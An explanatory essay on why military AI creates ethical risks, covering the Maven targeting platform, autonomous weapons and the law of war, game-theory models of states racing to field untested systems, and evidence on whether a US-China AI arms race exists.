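# Why military AI creates ethical risks: competition, opacity and immature technology

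## What are the ethical risks of military AI, and what would count as a cause of them?

Military AI is machine-learning or other AI software that armed forces use, in work that ranges from intelligence analysis and planning to the firing of weapons. In machine learning, programmers do not write out the rules for telling a truck from a tank; the software derives them from large numbers of examples. Much of the military use is humdrum. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the forecasting of equipment failures and the matching of personnel to jobs alongside intelligence analysis. It puts the AI-related part of the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 at $58.5 billion. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War.)

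The ethical debate concerns a smaller set of uses that affect who dies in a war and whether a war starts or spreads. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN arms treaty since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for such rules again, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC is the neutral organisation that states have charged with protecting people in armed conflict.

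### Three uses of AI in war

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person who makes the decision. It often relies on target recognition, in which a computer-vision model searches images for objects that resemble the military equipment in its training data. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform, does both. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over and built the current platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024.

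The Pentagon now uses Maven routinely. A Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that such a weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature or the speed and heading of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not contain any AI. Landmines and the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles both fit the definition. Mines aside, armed forces mostly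 use autonomous weapons against military objects, away from civilians, with an operator who can call off the attack. The ICRC warns that these limits could erode as militaries bring AI into targeting and widen the range of targets.

Autonomous weapons differ from decision support in when a human makes the choice. An officer using Maven approves a particular target, while an officer who activates an autonomous weapon approves a type of target, within some area and for some length of time, and will probably not know what the weapon will hit or when.

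Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in response to requests, came into use for targeting later. Maven connects to them through a separate Palantir product, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's model Claude provided the language model functions into 2026. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, describes using them to help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action, and to find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. An unnamed official from the same agency estimated that they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but this is one person's estimate and deserves some caution.

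### How a target passes from sensor data to a strike

Soldiers call the sequence from first detecting a target to destroying it the "kill chain", as Al-Monitor (2026) explains in its account of Maven. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which viewers can follow a single vehicle through this sequence.

1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications supply data, and Maven brings them together on one map. Before such software, says Project Maven's founding director Drew Cukor, his staff spent 97 percent of their time just getting the data together.
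2. A computer-vision model finds something that resembles a military vehicle and draws a yellow box around it on the screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.
3. An analyst checks the label against the image and whatever other intelligence there is. The people who plan or order the attack must then judge whether the law permits it.
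4. A recommendation algorithm compares the aircraft and other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and proposes a match.
5. A commander chooses an option and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones or satellites record the result, and staff assess the damage.

Software does part of the work at nearly every step of targeting. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). How much control that approval gives people depends on how much of the process before and after it is automated. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, an article for the defence publisher Janes that draws on conversations with Palantir representatives, Rozouvan reports that parts of the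 platform allow enough automation for the system to connect sensor to weapon once an operator approves a target. This still counts as decision support because a person approves a specific target, but that approval is the only human act separating it from an autonomous weapon.

The published figures for Maven mostly concern speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Officials at the conference Harper covered cited 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That may be right, but these figures are not direct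 evidence either way. They do not include how many of the targets began as a yellow box, or how often the box was wrong.

### The rules of war and the ethical risks

Three rules of the law of war govern every attack, including, according to the ICRC, attacks that use AI. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to make every feasible check before they strike. The rules appear in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC considers them customary law, which also binds states that never joined the treaty.

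Applying these rules takes more than recognising objects. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for his own gain, but loses it for as long as the act lasts if he is taking them to the enemy. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. The ICRC therefore holds that a human must make the legal judgement, even when software contributes to it.

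Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed 29 experts for the US Air Force. Their report, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), sorts the risks into three widely used groups: ethical, operational (unreliable or hacked systems) and strategic (war becoming more likely or harder to contain). The research dates from 2017 and 2018, so its account of the technology is out of date, but the risks it lists are still relevant. Operational failures matter ethically because of the harms they lead to. The harms fall into five kinds.

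The most obvious ethical risk of military AI is the killing of people whom the law protects. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look like one about to fire it. But software could either increase or reduce civilian deaths. The ICRC, which is critical of autonomous weapons, accepts in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm, for instance by tracking where civilians are, recognising protective emblems or helping planners choose a less destructive munition.

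A related worry is that nobody will be held responsible for some of the harm military AI causes. Programmers, analysts and commanders may each contribute so little to the harm, or know so little about what the software did, that blaming any of them seems unfair. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Another risk is unintended escalation, in which a crisis or limited war grows although no government wanted it to. Speed is the most commonly suspected cause. If each side's software detects and responds faster than people can deliberate, a false alarm may trigger a real attack before anyone has questioned it. The discussion papers in the United Nations' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe how American leaders changed their minds during the Cuban Missile Crisis about whether to attack the Soviet Union. A machine authorized in advance to act would not have reconsidered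 as they did.

AI might also make governments more willing to use force. A government that can fight with fewer of its own soldiers in danger risks less political backlash by starting a war. Wu Jinhuai, who wrote one of the UN discussion papers, by contrast expects automation to make the outcome of wars easier to forecast, so that states would fight only when they had a strong chance of winning, and wars might become rarer. Both arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, and so far there is little observed evidence for either.

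The remaining objection is that a machine's decision to kill violates the dignity of the person killed, even when that person is a lawful target and the machine makes no mistake. A 2022 report from the RCRC Conference, a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, objects that autonomous weapons would replace human decisions about life and death "with sensors, software and machine processes". One can reply that landmines and artillery shells also kill without regard for the victim, and that a dead soldier gains little from having had a human enemy. Defenders tend to answer that a human should at least have faced the decision to kill.

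Public opinion does not settle whether weapons should be allowed to kill without human authorisation. Morgan and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 Americans and found strong support for requiring an operator to authorise any attack that takes human life. But respondents were more willing to let autonomous weapons kill if US forces were losing a battle, and especially if the enemy was already using such weapons.

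### Telling a root cause from a trigger

These are all hazards, meaning harms that may occur. Their causes are a separate question, but public argument often confuses the two. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* provides an example. The White House claimed that every target in Iran was a legitimate military one, *The New York Times* and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics claimed that overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors. Photographs can show that a building was destroyed, but establishing whether AI contributed requires other evidence. The same is true of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

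Suppose a vision model labels a bus as a troop carrier, a tired analyst confirms the label, and a missile kills the passengers. The wrong label and the analyst's confirmation are triggers, the events that set off this particular harm. A root cause is a standing condition that made such events likely. Even if a more alert analyst had caught the error, that condition would have remained, and a similar strike might have happened later.

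A factor must pass two tests to count as a root cause. First, the harm would have been less likely without the factor if everything else had stayed the same. Second, the factor recurs across cases, in other armies and with other software. Neither test is enough alone. The war passes the first test, since without it there would have been no missile and no dead passengers, but it does not explain why this strike went wrong when thousands of others did not. Satellite imagery passes the second, since it is used in nearly every modern air strike, lawful or unlawful, but removing it would probably make mistakes more common.

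The first test is only whether the harm would have been less likely without the proposed cause, because one disaster can have several sufficient causes. If the analyst would have made the same mistake with a printed photograph, the vision model was not a cause of it. The fair comparison is therefore with what the same people would have done with older tools, and people using those tools have also bombed the wrong buildings.

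The answer can also depend on whether one counts the risk per strike or the total harm. An army that makes 100 strikes a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong makes two wrongful strikes a day. If new software halves the error rate to 1 percent but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, there are ten wrongful strikes a day. The software has made each strike less dangerous, but it may still have led to more civilian deaths. These figures are made up, but the tenfold increase is the one that CSIS reports for Maven.

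The dignity objection does not fit the first test well. If it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill, the harm occurs even when nothing else goes wrong. We can still ask why an armed force chose to let a machine decide.

Writers commonly give four explanations for these hazards. The first is competition between states: a government that fears falling behind a rival fields a system sooner, or in a harder setting, than it otherwise would. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, warns that such competition makes it more likely that AI will be used in environments for which it is not suited. The second is opacity, which means that people cannot find out why a system gave a particular output and so have little to check it against. The third is technology that is not ready for war, where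 good data are scarce and the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour. The fourth is institutional haste, when ministries, commands and contractors put a system into service before the testing, training and rules for it exist. These four explanations may not be independent. Morgan and colleagues feared that competition would push states to adopt military AI before they had policies to keep it safe and reliable. If so, institutional haste would be partly an effect of competition.

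## How could competition lead a state to field AI that it knows is unsafe?

A government can know that an AI system is unsafe, wish that nobody used such systems, and still have reason to field its own, even if its officials are careful and well informed. The explanation comes from the study of arms races and predates AI.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) notes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. States rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. Germany knew that its colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British navy, but when it built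 its own fleet before the First World War, Britain saw that fleet as a weapon against it.

Military AI fits this pattern well. Better target recognition helps an army find tanks invading its country, and it helps just as much with an invasion. A rival can count ships from a satellite, but it can't see how good a model is or how much it was tested. It has to guess, and a cautious planner will probably guess that the model is good.

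Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive such a mistake can wait and see. Before the hydrogen bomb was built, American officials disagreed about whether the United States was in that position. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US lead was large enough to keep the country safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while the programme's advocates thought catastrophe would then be almost certain.

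### A game with two states

Suppose two states, A and B, have each built a targeting system. Each can test it fully before use or field it early. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. A state that fields early while its rival is still testing gains an edge worth 4, and the rival loses 4. If both field early, neither has an edge. A state that fields early also loses 2 from expected accidents, meaning the harm of each possible accident multiplied by its probability.

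| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 2 |
| A fields early | A: 2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B tests, A gets 0 by testing and 2 by fielding early. If B fields early, A gets −4 by testing and −2 by fielding early. A therefore does two points better by fielding early, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both field early and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both tested. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

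The accidents are already in the calculation. Both governments know about them, and both field the system anyway.

Officials sometimes rank outcomes this way. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memo recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

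If the accident cost rises from 2 to 5, fielding early against a rival that tests gives 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from testing. Fielding early against a rival that also fields early gives −5, which is worse than the −4 from testing. Both states therefore test, even without a treaty or trust in each other. In this game, fielding early is the better choice when the accident cost is smaller than the edge.

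The rule is this simple only because the gain from being ahead equals the loss from being behind. Suppose the loss from accidents is still 5 and the gain from being ahead is still 4, but the loss from being behind is 6. A state then does best to test if its rival tests (0 against −1) and to field early if its rival fields early (−5 against −6). Both states testing and both fielding early are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Jervis describes the same structure using Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters all eat well if they trap the stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

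Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find such a situation in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone. If a disaster would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In another case, the leader pauses while the state behind it carries on because it sees a small chance to overtake. Superintelligence is very different from targeting software, but the same logic of thresholds applies: whether competition produces a race depends on how the stakes compare with each other.

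### Harm that a government does not count

The game with an accident cost of 5 ended well because each state counted all of the harm. Many of the people a faulty targeting system kills are foreign civilians, who do not vote in the country that fields it. Suppose each government gives their deaths so little weight that it counts only 40 percent of the total harm. It then counts an accident cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2 and faces the same choice as in the table. Both states field early, and each system does harm worth 5, although its government believes it has lost only 2.

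The general condition is that early fielding pays when

share of harm counted × accident cost < edge.

With an advantage worth 4 and accident harm of 5, the incentive to race returns as soon as a government counts less than 80 percent of the harm, which is a fairly mild discount and does not require callousness.

One explanation for why states have so seldom used biological weapons, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, is that they may well infect the user. By contrast, a missile that hits the wrong house in another country poses no such risk to the people who fired it.

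In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states also differ in how bad they consider a disaster. States that mind less take less care, and their rivals then take less care too, even if they mind a great deal, because they have to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to mind more than autocracies do, since research on war suggests that democracies try harder to limit casualties. That care may not extend to foreign civilians, because the voters who make a democratic government careful mostly live far from its targets.

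The 40 percent in the example is hypothetical. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that states give different weights to disasters, but they do not measure those weights. A state could give foreign deaths more weight because of pressures such as objections from allies, the courts, or the risk that killing civilians will turn a population against the army responsible. A government that takes the law of war seriously would not discount these deaths.

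### Accidents that spread beyond their maker

Unsafe military AI can also harm rival states. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, former US navy secretary Richard Danzig argues that military superiority is not the same as security. Based on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he expects that the United States will at times lose control of what it creates. Deterrence can discourage attacks but not accidents, because accidents are unintentional. Rivals also tend to copy a new technology soon after it appears, and they may spend less on safety. A country that pushes ahead can therefore be exposed to its followers' accidents as well as its own.

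The game shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose the harm from an accident is still 5 and each state counts all the harm it suffers, but half the harm from any accident falls on the other side. A state then suffers only 2.5 from its own early fielding, which is less than the edge of 4, so both states field early. Each suffers half the harm from its own accidents and half from its rival's, and both end at −5. Each state is less cautious because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same effect when they let the loser of a race contribute to the danger, for example by running risky tests of its own.

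Danzig concludes that the United States should help its opponents control their technology through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties. If half of B's accidents harm A, then A gains from making B's systems safer, even if B is its opponent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would hit both sides. In the model, each state expects to suffer that loss whether or not it races, so the loss gives it no reason to hold back, and both race however large the catastrophe would be.

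This applies poorly to most military AI. When an army's software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, that army could have saved the passengers by testing more, whatever its rival was doing. It applies better to unintended escalation, since either side's system might start a war that ruins both. Even there, two hair-trigger systems are presumably more dangerous than one, so restraint by one side would still reduce the danger somewhat.

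### When more rivals and more information make a race more dangerous

The game above offers only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which any number of teams decide how much safety to give up. The paper focuses on the race to build the first truly powerful AI, but also applies the model to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

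Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

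Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. In those cases it now has a slightly more dangerous system, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

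*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose *μ* = 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain from dropping every precaution, and enmity *e* = 1. With two teams, the formula gives full safety and no risk of disaster. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. A team with many rivals will probably not win anyway, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the risk to 20 percent.

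Less obviously, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and the same *μ* and *e*, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 33 percent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk rises to 42 percent, because the leader cuts its safety whenever it sees that the other team is close behind.

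Neither effect always holds. Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

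The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. When a race is not very decisive, cutting safety improves a state's chances only slightly, so states take few risks. Telling both states how they compare then tends to make the race safer, since a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing. In a highly decisive race, the same information makes the race more dangerous, because two states that learn they are nearly level will cut safety drastically.

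Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were in a close race, and they sped up. The cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it. Missile counts are also a poor measure of how much safety a country gave up.

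Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting on safety in a race to build a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because coming second is only slightly worse than coming first. A targeting platform that improves with each update looks more like a fighter jet than the first atomic bomb, because there is no point at which one side has won. But a leader who believes AI will decide everything will treat the race as decisive even if it isn't, and some leaders talk as if they believe this. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

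In both of these models, each side chooses once and cannot react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two AI firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

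Secrecy is harmful here because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The contrast with Armstrong and colleagues comes largely from timing. A team that learns its rival's capability once, just before it chooses, can only use the knowledge to compete. But if the two sides watch each other over years, each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

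Armies may be unwilling to allow that much monitoring. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes up an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the inspections that would prove compliance also reveal secrets, which endangers the inspected state. The problem seems severe for military AI, because an inspector who could confirm how thoroughly an army had tested its targeting model would also learn where the model fails, which an enemy would want to know.

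### The argument from speed

A state can also gain an edge by acting faster in combat. Suppose an air-defence system needs two seconds to detect a threat and fire, and a human check adds ten. If both sides keep the check, neither is at a disadvantage. If one side removes it, that side fires ten seconds sooner, and the other must remove it too or lose the exchange. Once both have removed it, they are evenly matched again, but no human is there to catch a false alarm. This is the same game as before, except that states give up the human check instead of full testing. It explains how armed forces could end up with autonomous weapons that none of their governments wanted.

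Danzig judges that keeping people "in the loop" of operations that involve new technology is "of little and declining benefit". If he is right, removing this human check reduces safety less than it seems to, but only because the check provided little protection.

The argument from speed is strongest when the target can shoot back or escape during a human check. An incoming missile may hit before an operator can finish checking, but a building on a target list will still be there an hour later, and an army can hire staff to check it. Officials gave a rate of about 340 targets a day for Maven in the war with Iran. At that rate, spending an hour checking each target would take 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts, which is not many for a major military. An hour does matter when a commander wants to strike thousands of targets before the enemy disperses. But competition in speed explains the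 loss of human checks in fights between machines much better than it explains hurried checks on fixed buildings.

### Whether unsafe AI gives an edge at all

All of these race models assume that making AI safer means giving something else up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explicitly assumes that safety work slows the growth of capability, and from this derives a race to the lowest workable level of safety. There are good reasons to doubt that this assumption holds in war.

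An unreliable weapon can lose a battle, which gives states a reason to test. Suppose an untested system in the game delivers its edge only 40 percent of the time. The expected edge then falls from 4 to 1.6, less than the loss of 2 from accidents, so both states go back to testing. An essay reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) similarly argues that AI could improve warfighting if the Pentagon could predict its effects accurately, but that the Pentagon currently cannot.

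Safety work can also improve performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and co-authors in which investment in safety and investment in progress complement each other. This could be true of target recognition, where a test that reveals that a model confuses tanks with decoys also helps the army that runs it to win. The army then loses mainly time by testing, and an army that skips the test keeps its edge only until its rival finishes testing.

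Some states may still feel they have no time to make their AI safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that has fallen behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. When rivals are very hostile, it may use the technology while still behind. A state that is losing a war may prefer an unreliable weapon to none. Similarly, the Americans surveyed by Morgan and colleagues were more willing to accept autonomous weapons if their own side was losing.

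The objection that unsafe weapons lose battles also applies to some faults more than others. If a vision model fails to detect enemy tanks, the army that relies on it suffers, so it has a strong incentive to find the fault before the enemy does. If the model labels a civilian bus as a troop carrier, the army wastes a missile and kills the passengers. The wasted missile gives the army some incentive to fix this fault, but a much weaker one. Competition is therefore likely to push armies towards systems that are reliable enough to win with but still dangerous to civilians.

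## Is there really an AI arms race, and have states held back?

This argument assumes that states are competing over military AI hard enough to change how they test it. People have talked of an AI arms race for about a decade. In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons.

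### What counts as an arms race

Political scientists use "arms race" more narrowly. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that military AI did not qualify under a definition Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under that definition, two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other, not for domestic reasons. The states must be roughly comparable in strength, and each must base much of its foreign and defence policy on what the other does. Wallace put normal growth in spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Britain and Germany met this standard when they built up their fleets before the First World War. A state that merely modernises its forces does not, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

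Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and interdependence, but he thought military AI did not meet the one about spending. The research service Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 budget year, about 0.7 percent of its total budget. Scharre also objected that AI is not a weapon, and compared it to electricity, which armies use but countries mostly adopt for other reasons.

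### Spending since 2020

The spending figure is now out of date. The Congressional Research Service puts the AI-related part of the Pentagon's request for 2027 at $58.5 billion, almost twelve times the 2020 estimate. This means spending grew by about 42 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

The two figures are not fully comparable, because one is an outside estimate of research and development, while the other covers everything AI-related in a request that Congress may not grant in full. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, if officials now count as AI some drones they would once have counted as aircraft. But even if half of the $58.5 billion were relabelled, the rest would have grown by nearly 29 percent a year.

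This still doesn't make it an arms race in Wallace's sense, because he measured whole military budgets. Adding $53.5 billion over seven years to a $700 billion budget raises it by only about 1 percent a year. By this test, AI alone could hardly cause an arms race.

The test's reliance on budgets seems to me a weakness when applied to software. Battleships were so expensive that a naval race was bound to show up in the budget. Software is cheap to copy, and an army that skips tests to field it sooner saves money. States could therefore be competing in the way that endangers civilians while their budgets grew at a normal rate.

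China does not publish what it spends on military AI, so nobody can check whether both countries' spending is rising abnormally at the same time. Many of the large sums quoted in discussions of a US-Chinese AI race are private, commercial investment in models, chips and data centres. Scharre pointed out that including this investment would raise the total but weaken the case for an *arms* race, since most of the money does not go into weapons.

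The two kinds of AI do overlap. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Its existing export controls rest partly on concern that such chips could strengthen China's military, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The competition over chips is real, but it does not show how carefully either army tests a targeting system.

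### Cutting corners without an arms race

Scharre argued that whatever states spend on AI, and even without an arms race, they face a security dilemma, and that the wish to field AI before a rival does could start a "race to the bottom" on safety. He also worried that competition in speed could push people out of decisions. Financial markets have had a similar problem. Trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can impose such a halt on two armies.

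Armed forces often build equipment to tougher standards than commercial firms do, but they also accept more danger than most employers would. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the US forces.

Scharre's most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19.

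The Osprey shows that a bureaucracy that looks careful can still skip tests, but the case is better evidence of institutional haste than of foreign competition. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Indifference to foreign deaths cannot explain the Pentagon's decision either, because the people at risk were its own troops.

Slow development does not guarantee careful testing either, since a military can spend years arguing about contracts and then rush the tests. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

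### What China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel have done

There is more public evidence about other states' motives than about their testing. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its opponents can. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Some Chinese scholars have also written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". People who predict such a battlefield do not necessarily want one, and Beijing's official statements call for AI to remain under human control.

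A US national commission on AI judged that Russia and China were likely to field systems tested less rigorously than American ones. This may be right. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones, which suggests a greater tolerance for danger. But the commission was predicting what rivals would do, and submarine accidents are at best indirect evidence about software.

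Ukraine has perhaps the strongest reason of any state to field AI quickly, since it is fighting a larger army. Yet it has signed a declaration on responsible military AI, and it was among the states that supported or would accept a binding UN protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is some evidence that a state at war can want limits, though not strong evidence, because Ukraine could support the protocol knowing that Russia would probably block it.

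Israel's use of military AI is harder to explain as part of an arms race. It has reportedly used a system called Lavender to suggest people as targets in Gaza, where its opponent has no comparable technology. Iran also lacks comparable technology in its war with the United States. Fear that the enemy's AI would get ahead cannot explain haste in either war. The United States may have built its tools with China in mind and then used them against Iran, in which case competition would still be a more distant cause. The war between Russia and Ukraine fits the theory much better because both sides adapt to each other.

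### Declarations without obligations

States have tried several times to agree on limits. In 2023 the United States issued a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which other states could endorse. A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began the same year. Around 60 countries, including the United States, supported the modest texts from its first two meetings.

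At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that the United States and China declined. The declaration sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, thorough testing, and training for the people who use the weapons. It has no legal force, and its request that states share information about their oversight applies only "where consistent with national security".

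The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. But delegates also attributed the missing signatures to tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements at all. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable because the new text was more concrete. The fall in signatures therefore cannot be used to measure how intense the competition has become.

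### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks could in principle produce binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks cover only autonomous weapons, so even a strict new protocol would barely affect decision-support systems such as Maven.

In 2026 the talks seemed to make progress. A group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly supported a call to negotiate one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners then asked the treaty's review conference in November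 for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries formally proposed negotiations.

The conference ended early on 21 November without such a mandate. States agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

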